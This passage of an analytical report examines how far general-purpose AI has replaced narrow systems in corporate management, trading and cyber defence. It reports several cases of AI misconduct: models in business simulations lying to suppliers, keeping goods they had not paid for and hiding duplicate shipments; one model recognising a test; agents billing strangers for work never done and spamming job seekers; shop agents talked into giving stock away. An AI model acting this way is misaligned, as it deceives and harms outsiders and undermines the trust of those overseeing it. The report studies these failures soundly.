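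Convenience is a simpler explanation. A manager who already has a language-model assistant for email can paste a strategy paper into it, whether or not a narrow alternative exists. Both explanations probably apply, but they explain why managers use general AI to help with their work and don't imply that companies have let it choose the strategy.

### How executives use general-purpose AI

Senior people are more likely than their staff to use AI at work. *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* (2026), based on a Gallup survey of 22,368 American workers in late 2025, found that 69% of leaders used AI at work at least a few times a year, compared with 55% of managers and 40% of employees who managed nobody. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reported that by the third quarter of 2026, 53% of all employees used AI at least a few times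 a year and 16% used it daily. The few-times-a-year measure includes people who rarely use AI, and the questions covered AI of any kind.

Executives spend little time using AI. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly and a quarter didn't use it at all. Average use was an hour and a half a week, or 3% of a 50-hour week. That is enough time to summarise board papers or test an argument before a meeting, but it doesn't suggest that executives are handing their jobs over to AI.

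Effects on profit are also limited. In PwC's survey of 4,454 chief executives, published in January 2026, 56% said AI had neither raised revenue nor cut costs, while 12% said it had done both. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that AI had affected operating profit at 37% of companies, about the same share as a year earlier. Better strategic decisions might take years to raise profits, so these figures are weak evidence about the quality of AI's advice.

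Surveys rarely cover who made the final decision. One exception is a 2025 survey of 300 executives at large American companies, commissioned by the software company SAP. In it, 44% said they would use AI's advice to override a decision they had already planned, and 38% said they would trust AI to make business decisions for them. SAP sells AI to such companies, and the executives' answers were hypothetical. Still, an executive who changes a decision on AI's advice gives up some influence over it while keeping the authority to decide, as Drexler's critics might expect.

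### A simulated car company

Several groups have tried putting a general-purpose model in charge of a business. *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, a September 2024 *Harvard Business Review* article by researchers connected with Cambridge's business school, describes one of the first well-known attempts, a game in which each player ran a simulated car company. The 344 human players, including students and executives at a South Asian bank, set prices, designed products and chose what to invest in, and a virtual board could dismiss anyone who performed badly. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, played the same game.

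GPT-4o beat the best human participants on most measures, including market share and profitability, but the virtual board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best students. The model had optimised for earlier conditions and performed badly when demand suddenly collapsed, as happened during the Covid-19 pandemic. The bank executives made a similar mistake.

The result is suggestive, but a game makes strategy more like airline pricing, because its designers supply the list of choices, the numbers are accurate and the consequences arrive within minutes. A real chief executive has to work out what the choices are and persuade people to carry them out. GPT-4o is also far behind the models of late 2026.

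### A year with a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a longer test built by the start-up Andon Labs, a model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine, and has one simulated year to make money. It must find suppliers, negotiate by email, order stock and set prices. Some suppliers cheat or go bankrupt, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end. Each decision is easy, but the model makes many of them and has to remember what it did months earlier.

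Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average balances as of September 2026, here rounded to the nearest $100:

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

The best model turned $500 into about $15,500, though Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. The middle rankings in the table are uncertain because each average comes from only five or six runs, and the margin of error for Opus 5 alone is about $2,100. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, so newer Claude models are not reliably better at running a shop.

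The models' methods are more worrying than their scores. All three models tested in September deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms that the supplier had already agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to conceal duplicate shipments. When Andon Labs had the three compete at the same location in four games, they didn't collude on prices, and GPT-6 Sol won three. A company that judged its AI manager only by profit would have preferred GPT-6 Sol and might not have discovered the unpaid bills until later.

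Another weakness of simulations is that models increasingly recognise them. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on Andon Labs' findings, the model recalled details of the paper describing the test, including how each product's sales respond to price. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake. It also haggled weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its low rank may therefore reflect how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested, and its conduct in a real shop could be better or worse.

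### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs had already moved from simulation to a real shop in 2025, when they put a version of Claude in charge of a small fridge of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over Slack. It could keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work and also acted as the wholesaler, though the model was not told this.

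The first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money. Employees talked Claudius into giving discounts and selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. At one point, Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Better models probably helped, but so did ordinary software. Claudius gained a system to track customers and orders, an inventory that always showed what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. One of the most effective changes was a rule requiring it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic concluded that it had rediscovered the value of bureaucracy. The company never gave Claudius a payment interface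 for its own purchases, so a person had to approve them.

A second agent, titled chief executive, helped much less. It set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but the agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for each one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. They ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same weaknesses, and an AI supervisor that makes the same mistakes as the manager it supervises is a poor substitute for a board.

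Both agents were also easy to mislead. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. An employee also persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on the chief executive's name, and Claudius eventually announced that a staff member had been elected to the job. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered someone security work at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

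Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* run their own version, and the reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them act like a friend who wants to be nice. That tendency is a serious handicap in any domain where opponents try to exploit the model, as a few office pranksters did here.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

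In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop run by a Claude-based agent called Luna. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Luna as responsible for hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while people serve customers and fill the shelves. Luna started with $100,000 and had $60,000 left after five months, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays a report by SFGate. If the shop kept losing $8,000 a month, it would run out of money in under eight months, with about two years left on its three-year lease. Some of the early spending must have been on opening the shop, so the losses may slow.

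The Stockholm café, which opened the same month under a Gemini-based agent called Mona, has done no better. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for baristas and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. By May, the café had sold $5,700 worth of goods and had less than $5,000 left of an initial $21,000, much of which had been spent on setting up (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). In November, it made fewer than ten sales on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

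Many of Mona's mistakes involved ordering stock. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) lists 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. An Andon Labs staff member blamed the model's limited memory, since old orders drop out of the text it can process.

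Ordinary stock-control software would probably have prevented most of this. It keeps a permanent record of every order, and companies long ago automated repeated decisions like reordering bread. Project Vend became more profitable partly because Anthropic gave the model such records. The two shops are therefore a poor test of whether general AI can do work that narrow software can't, but they suggest that a general manager, human or artificial, needs narrow tools for routine work.

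When managing staff, Luna lost track of a lateness policy it had written. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of the policy. Most human managers would also have dismissed the worker, perhaps sooner.

That reminder also casts doubt on how far the agent acts alone. Andon Labs describes its shops as having no human decision-makers (Fortune, 2026). But SFGate's reporter wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp the agent's decisions, and a clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the shop and the AI had a checklist. The clerk sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also kept asking him to pick up a "coaster" that was really an electrical cover built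 into the floor. He still called Luna a decent manager and liked its flexibility about time off. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and calls the shop an experiment, not a commercial venture, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. An ordinary owner would have less reason to tolerate the losses.

### Agents that start their own companies

Later trials gave models more freedom and much less time. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that providers blocked it, then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers from an online forum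 and sent them spam. Muse was inactive for more than 40 hours in a row. The agents cost about $2,800 to run and spent $360 on purchases.

The most recent trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, had stricter rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses on 30 November 2026. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a way to take payments and no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The models weren't allowed to contact strangers to sell to them, had to offer easy refunds, and had to sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

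All 15 businesses lost money over 77 hours. One, Santa Picked Up, made four sales and lost $177, while Same Day Funeral Programs made two and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. It spent little on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service.

A model that did nothing would have won, so the ranking is a poor measure of management ability. Most companies with human founders also lose money in their first three days. A better trial would last at least a year and give human founders the same money and rules. None of these real-world trials had such a comparison, so a person might also have struggled to make money from the café or the gift shop.

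The trials also leave out most of what the chief executive of a large company does. No model had to win over a hostile shareholder, close a factory or choose between two capable deputies. The trials are most informative about long-running, low-stakes work with many small decisions, where the models' weaknesses include poor memory, gullibility and deceptive behavior.

Outsiders bore some of the harm. Mona submitted a diagram to the Stockholm police that they sent back for revision, and it often emailed suppliers with the subject line "EMERGENCY" to undo its own orders. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) objects that such experiments take time from people who never agreed to take part, and he wants a person to approve any action that affects others. These trials fit the assumption behind the objection to early general AI, that firms automate more readily when someone else bears part of the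 harm. They also show why a successful company might hesitate, since it could damage its reputation with suppliers.

### AI board members and chief executives

Some companies have announced that AI holds a senior position. The titles suggest much more authority than the systems have.

| System | Organisation | Year | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm | 2014 | Announced with a vote on investments, later described as an observer |
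| Tang Yu | A subsidiary of NetDragon, a Chinese games company | 2022 | "Rotating" chief executive that supplies data and analysis |
| Mika | Dictador, a drinks company | 2022 | Chief executive in name, while people make the major decisions |
| Aiden Insight | International Holding Company (IHC), Abu Dhabi | 2024 | Board observer without a vote |
| SKAI | Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund | 2025 | Announced as a voting board member |

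VITAL was a narrow AI system that looked for patterns in data about biotechnology companies, such as their funding and clinical trials, and recommended whether to invest in them. If a seat in the boardroom counts as adoption, corporate management also adopted narrow AI before general-purpose AI, although the firm's directors were free to ignore its recommendations.

IHC is one of the most valuable listed companies in the Middle East. Its AI system, Aiden Insight, analyses the company's data and follows discussions at board meetings, but it can't vote. This is the advisory role we would expect if the accountability objection is correct.

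In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, a fund that owns large stakes in Kazakhstan's railways, oil and uranium, said that SKAI, a system trained on its internal documents and past decisions, had become a full voting member of its board. If the vote counts, this is a rare case of a general-purpose system with formal authority over very large decisions. Even then, the human directors can outvote it. Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to be directors, but the fund operates partly under its own law, so a court would have to decide whether a motion that passed by SKAI's single vote was valid.

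The fund's board could help show whether SKAI has ever changed an outcome by publishing how often SKAI voted against the majority and whether it ever broke a tie. Without such records, the appointment is better evidence of what the fund wanted to announce than of who makes its decisions.

### What the law requires of directors

In much of the world, an AI system can't lawfully be a director. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires each board member to be "a natural person". Germany has a similar rule for the management boards of its public companies. In Britain, a company needs at least one human director, but another company can currently serve as a second director.

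These rules limit who can sit on the board more than what software may do. Under Delaware law, a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so directors can delegate a great deal as long as they supervise the work. Other legal forms are less strict. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that the owners of a limited liability company could sign an agreement binding it to follow an algorithm's decisions, and that they could then withdraw, leaving nobody in charge. It is uncertain whether courts would accept this, but a founder could try it more easily than a listed company could.

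Directors who rely on AI remain responsible for their own judgement. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from an outside expert whom the company chose with reasonable care. Because the law refers to an expert as a "person", it might not protect a director who relied directly on a language model, though it would probably protect one who relied on a finance chief who had used the same model. This gives boards a reason to get AI advice through a human adviser, even if the adviser adds little.

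Two cases show that courts expect directors to inform themselves about what they approve. In 1985 Delaware's supreme court held directors of Trans Union personally liable for approving a sale of the company after a two-hour meeting, with hardly any documents to study. In 2011 an Australian court found that directors of the property group Centro had breached their duties by approving accounts that listed about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on staff and auditors, but the judge said they had to read and understand the accounts themselves. A director who read only an AI summary of the board papers would be in a similar position.

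Directors' personal risk is smaller than these cases suggest. After the Trans Union decision, Delaware allowed companies to protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith, and most large companies did so. Boeing's shareholders sued its directors for failing to monitor safety before the two crashes described earlier, and the directors' insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement. The law therefore gives directors a strong reason to document that they considered a decision, which an AI system can help them do, and a weaker reason to consider it carefully.

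### Whether insurers cover AI

If insurers pay for most of directors' mistakes, the terms of insurance may matter as much as the law. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their coverage. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with such exclusions. Berkley's exclusion was the broadest, applying to any actual or alleged use of AI, and was intended for several kinds of policy, including directors' liability. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability from January 2026.

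Verisk's exclusion applies only to generative AI, so a company could avoid it by using a narrow system instead. An exclusion as broad as Berkley's could also apply to the pricing software that an airline has used for years, in which case the airline would still face the exclusion if it avoided language models.

Other insurers sell cover for AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from faulty chatbots through a start-up called Armilla. Insurers can price the risk if they can measure a system's error rate, which favours narrow AI, and general AI in repetitive tasks such as customer service. The risk that a model will recommend a disastrous merger is much harder to price.

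These exclusions make it more plausible that managers who leave decisions to AI could lose their insurance cover. But the exclusions are optional and mostly depend on whether a company used AI, not on whether a person approved the result. A manager could lose cover under Berkley's wording even after checking every AI recommendation.

### Start-ups and established companies

Sotala expected the risk of a malfunction to restrain established companies and give start-ups an opening. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues gives this some support, as it found more AI use in younger firms. But using AI is different from letting it act alone, and a young company may use it more because its staff are younger or its software is newer.

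The trials support the prediction more directly. The organisations that have handed an entire business to an agent are AI developers and small research companies, and Andon Labs now wants others to do the same. In September 2026 it opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform it uses to run its own businesses, which gives agents access to email, banking and a phone. However, these companies gain publicity, data and customers for their AI even when the shop fails, and a start-up that sells furniture would not. No AI-run business in these trials has come close to overtaking an established competitor.

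Established companies delegate many decisions to narrow systems. An airline's software can change fares overnight without human approval, and the airline accepts the risk because each error is small and it can soon tell from the results whether the system works. To test Sotala's prediction properly, researchers would need to compare young and old companies in the same industry, recording which decisions general-purpose AI makes without approval, how much money each decision can commit, and how often a person reverses it.

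## Financial trading and cyber defence

Trading and cyber defence both involve determined opponents and expensive mistakes. A trading firm can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in a morning, and a company that installs a faulty security update can shut down its own systems as thoroughly as an attacker would. These shared features can't explain why, in 2026, the fastest trading still depends on narrow software while general-purpose models have taken over much of the search for flaws in computer code.

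### How a high-speed strategy works

Many high-speed trading firms are market makers. They offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and they earn the difference. Their software has to predict where the price is going, turn the prediction into orders, and keep those orders within limits.

Suppose buyers are bidding $10.00 for 900 shares and sellers are asking $10.01 for 100. There is more demand than supply, so the price will probably rise. A common estimate weights each price by the number of shares on the other side:

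(10.01 × 900 + 10.00 × 100) / 1,000 = $10.009.

Real models use more inputs, such as the prices of related shares, but they also return a number. If the firm is offering shares at $10.01, it would now earn only a tenth of a cent on each, just as the price is about to rise, so a simple rule replaces the offer with one at $10.02. Separate code checks each order before it leaves the firm and rejects any that is wildly mispriced, duplicates another order or would take the firm past its limits. A 2010 rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to have such controls.

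Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured the speed of this competition in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, using message records from the London Stock Exchange. Firms raced each other for the same trade about once a minute in each large company's shares, and the most common race lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second. The fastest language model in Tan and colleagues' payment tests needed 0.8 seconds, at least 80,000 times as long. A model a hundred times faster would still be too slow. The competition has instead rewarded faster narrow systems, and trading firms have put simple predictions on specialised chips and moved their computers closer to the exchange's.

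A firm can still use a language model overnight to write or test the code that trades the next day.

### What failed at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares in 2012. On 1 August it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight had initially estimated the loss at $440 million, which is still the more familiar figure.

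The program that failed was an order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It did not predict prices. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

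Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg. So when 212 customer orders reached the eighth server in 2012, Power Peg kept sending new orders for each of them, resulting in 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which then began to run Power Peg too.

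Several safeguards could have limited the loss. Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Knight's positions reached about $6.65 billion. Senior staff saw them growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen fell behind when trading was heavy and didn't show the limits or where the shares were coming from.

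The router was a simple program, and a simple automatic cap would have contained its error. People "on the loop" didn't help much, because they couldn't diagnose the fault as fast as the router traded.

The accident also did little to slow automation. Knight merged with Getco, another high-speed trading firm, in July 2013 and later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013). This fits the arms-race prediction that accidents interrupt delegation only briefly, although rivals could reasonably have blamed Knight's missing controls rather than automated trading.

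### Language models in research and portfolio choice

An investor who holds shares for months has time to read company accounts, news and transcripts, and language models can help read them. In 2025 Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, estimated that Claude had raised the fund's productivity by about 20%, or 213,000 hours. The estimate measures time saved rather than investment returns, and Anthropic published it to promote its products.

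*Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, first released in 2023 and later extended) tested whether GPT-4, a general model with no special financial training, could interpret financial news. GPT-4 rated headlines published after its training data ended. On about 90% of days, a portfolio based on its ratings matched the direction of the market's first reaction, but investors couldn't have traded on that reaction. The ratings also predicted some of the slower price changes that followed, mainly for small companies and bad news. The profits shrank as more people used language models, which any rival can buy.

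Results are worse when models choose the investments. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025), Li, Kim and colleagues retested LLM-based strategies on more than 100 stocks over two decades. The advantages that earlier studies had reported shrank considerably. The strategies were too cautious when markets rose and too aggressive when they fell.

Even these tests may overstate how well language models perform, because the models can recall what happened next. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found in *The Memorization Problem* (2025) that models could recall exact past values of economic data, and that telling them not to use information about later events didn't work.

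Live trials avoid this problem. In late 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two weeks. Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek about 5%, while the other four lost between 31% and 63%. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) followed 21 models for 50 days and found that those with high scores on a popular chatbot ranking didn't necessarily invest better. These models are well behind those of late 2026, but newer models would face the same difficulty in showing that they invest well.

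Suppose a fund beats the market by 2 percentage points a year on average, and its yearly result varies around that average with a standard deviation of 10 points. After *n* years, its average lead divided by the uncertainty in that average is

2 / (10/√*n*) = 0.2√*n*.

Statisticians usually want a ratio of about 2 before they rule out luck, and reaching it would take 100 years. A high-speed strategy with a much smaller edge on each trade, say 2% of the standard deviation, could reach the same ratio after 10,000 independent trades, which it could make in a day.

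A trading firm can learn quickly whether to trust a narrow high-speed system, while a pension fund manager could use a language model for a whole career and still not know whether its choices were good. That uncertainty is a strong reason to keep the model as an adviser. Few of the British firms that answered the regulators' 2026 survey gave their agents much autonomy.

### Spam filters, malware classifiers and anomaly detectors

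Network defenders also started with narrow AI. By the early 2000s, many spam filters counted how often each word appeared in labelled spam and in ordinary email. If "prize" appears in 20% of spam and 1% of other messages, seeing it multiplies the odds of spam by 20. When half of all email is spam, that one word raises the probability from 50% to about 95%. Spammers soon learned to misspell such words, so the filters needed constant retraining.

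Malware classifiers learn in a similar way from files that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Anomaly detectors need fewer labels because they learn what is normal for each user or machine. One might raise an alert when an accountant who works office hours copies 10,000 files at three in the morning. Both kinds of system have stayed narrow because, like a bank's payment scorer, they have to check millions of events quickly and cheaply.

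At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in March 2025, recorded in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), David Ferris of the AI company Cohere still recommended AI largely for detecting patterns and anomalies and for sorting information. Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million of the best programmers, which could upset the balance between attack and defence. About a year later, general models began to upset that balance by finding flaws in software.

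### How general models took over the search for flaws

Narrow tools also came first in cyber defence. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and record which ones make it crash. They are fast and can run continuously, but they have no model of what the code is meant to do. Language models can read the code and reason about where its programmers made a mistake.

In about two years, general models went from finding almost no software flaws to finding thousands. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, dates the first previously unknown flaw found by an AI model to 2024. For most of 2025, developers reported such discoveries in single or double digits. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, found more than 500.

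On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, because attackers could use its skill at finding software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave the model to defenders, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, with up to $100 million in usage credits. One flaw the model found was 16 years old, in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times.

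Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its cyber skill to its ability to write code and reason. After OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came to a similar view. It thinks such skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. This is the best example in either field of general intelligence overtaking tools built for the job, as Sotala and Yampolskiy expected.

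A flaw is also much easier to check than an investment. If a model identifies an input that should crash a program, a tester can try it. In May, an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. The model was therefore better at finding flaws than at judging their severity, which is harder to test.

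Other users had mixed results. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had a false-alarm rate of about 30% with several frontier models until it gave them more information about its own systems, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised several false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily inspected program for transferring data.

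The curl result suggests that earlier tools had already found most of the detectable flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

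The gain in finding flaws is less certain. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations had also begun spending much more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. This makes it unclear how much of the increase is due to Mythos Preview, but it matters less to the case for general AI, since the earlier models were also general-purpose.

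Anthropic gradually widened access. In June it added about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and in October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals.

### The AI Security Institute's network test

Finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. AISI also tests whether a model can work its way through a whole simulated company network. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to do this, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts on a small, weakly defended network.

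By December, models could do much more. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a better-protected network whose designers had not deliberately left a way in. Both OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

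The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start. A real defender might notice an intruder within five hours. But an attacker who can try again for $50 doesn't need to succeed every time, so even a much lower success rate would be worrying.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. It wants them to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

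### How far defenders let AI act alone

Defenders have been much more willing to let general models search for flaws than to let them change live systems. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained why in September. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises his argument that an attacker's software gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defenders often have no such signal, and they act on systems that people are using. A firewall rule that blocks an intruder might also block the company's customers.

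Chismon therefore thinks a person must weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which resembles the accountability objection in corporate management. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk work, such as summarising reports of new threats, and judging other uses by how far-reaching, predictable and reversible by staff their effects are.

Isolating a machine is fairly easy to reverse. Some security products, including Microsoft's Defender, already disconnect a device or disable an account automatically when they detect an attack with high confidence. If the software wrongly isolates a laptop, its owner loses an hour or so of work, but wrongly isolating a hospital's main server does much more harm. These products mostly rely on narrower detection methods, so narrow systems were again the first allowed to act within seconds.

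The British government hopes to go further with its planned Cyber Shield, which would use agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and essential services. Futurescot describes the NCSC's vision of "blue" agents that would contain breaches at machine speed. Chismon says making such actions safe is still an unsolved problem. In August the NCSC advised organisations to restrict what agents can access and keep people overseeing them, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

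### The strain of rushed patches

Because general models find flaws so quickly, people have become the bottleneck. By 22 May Anthropic had told the maintainers of open-source software about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that owned their code moved faster, using Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

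The volume has continued to grow. In November, NCSC head Richard Horne said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month and that large suppliers were fixing hundreds in a single update. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

Any patch can also break something. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although neither an attacker nor a language model was involved.

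Suppose a company receives 300 patches, and each has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage if staff install it without testing. If they install them all untested, the company should expect 1.5 outages. Two weeks of testing would prevent those outages but leave 300 flaws open for 14 days. If attackers have a 0.01% chance of exploiting each flaw each day, the company should expect 0.42 successful attacks while it tests. If an attack costs as much as an outage, testing is the better choice. But if AI makes attackers ten times as likely to exploit each flaw, the expected number of attacks rises to 4.2, and the company should install the patches immediately.

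The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an opponent's AI can push a cautious organisation to act faster even though the organisation's patches are no safer than before. As the arms-race argument predicts, the organisation comes under pressure to skip tests or human approval. A company could reduce some of this pressure by using general models to test patches on a copy of its network.

### Why general AI leads in one field and not the other

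Each field contains tasks with very different demands, so it is more useful to compare the tasks than the fields as a whole.

| Task | Time for a decision | How people check the result | Main cost of an error | Role of AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed trading | Millionths of a second | Profit over thousands of trades | Losses that grow quickly without a cap | Narrow systems act alone within limits |
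| Portfolio choice | Days to months | Returns over many years | A large loss | General models mostly advise |
| Finding software flaws | Hours to weeks | Reproduce the flaw | Wasted staff time, or a missed flaw | General models search largely alone |
| Containing an attack | Seconds to hours | Often no clear signal | An outage or a successful attack | Narrow systems take some actions alone, while general models mostly advise |

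General models are too slow for high-speed trading but fast enough to choose investments and to look for security flaws. Of those two tasks, only the search for flaws gives results that are easy to verify. Mistakes in that search also do less damage, because a false report wastes a few hours of a tester's time, while a bad investment loses money.

Adoption also depends on how varied the inputs are. Source code comes in many languages and styles, most of which a general model can read, whereas a high-speed trading strategy uses the same few numbers all day. One of Anthropic's partner banks used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer that involved a hacked email account and fake phone calls. The sum was large enough to justify a slow investigation, and the evidence wouldn't have fitted into the table of data that a payment-scoring model uses.

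Opponents also interfere with these tasks to different degrees. Rival traders copy a profitable strategy until it stops working, and an intruder can write misleading text in the records that a defensive model reads. The part of cyber defence that general AI took over is finding flaws in programs, where an opponent has little chance to fool it because the flaw stays in place during the search.

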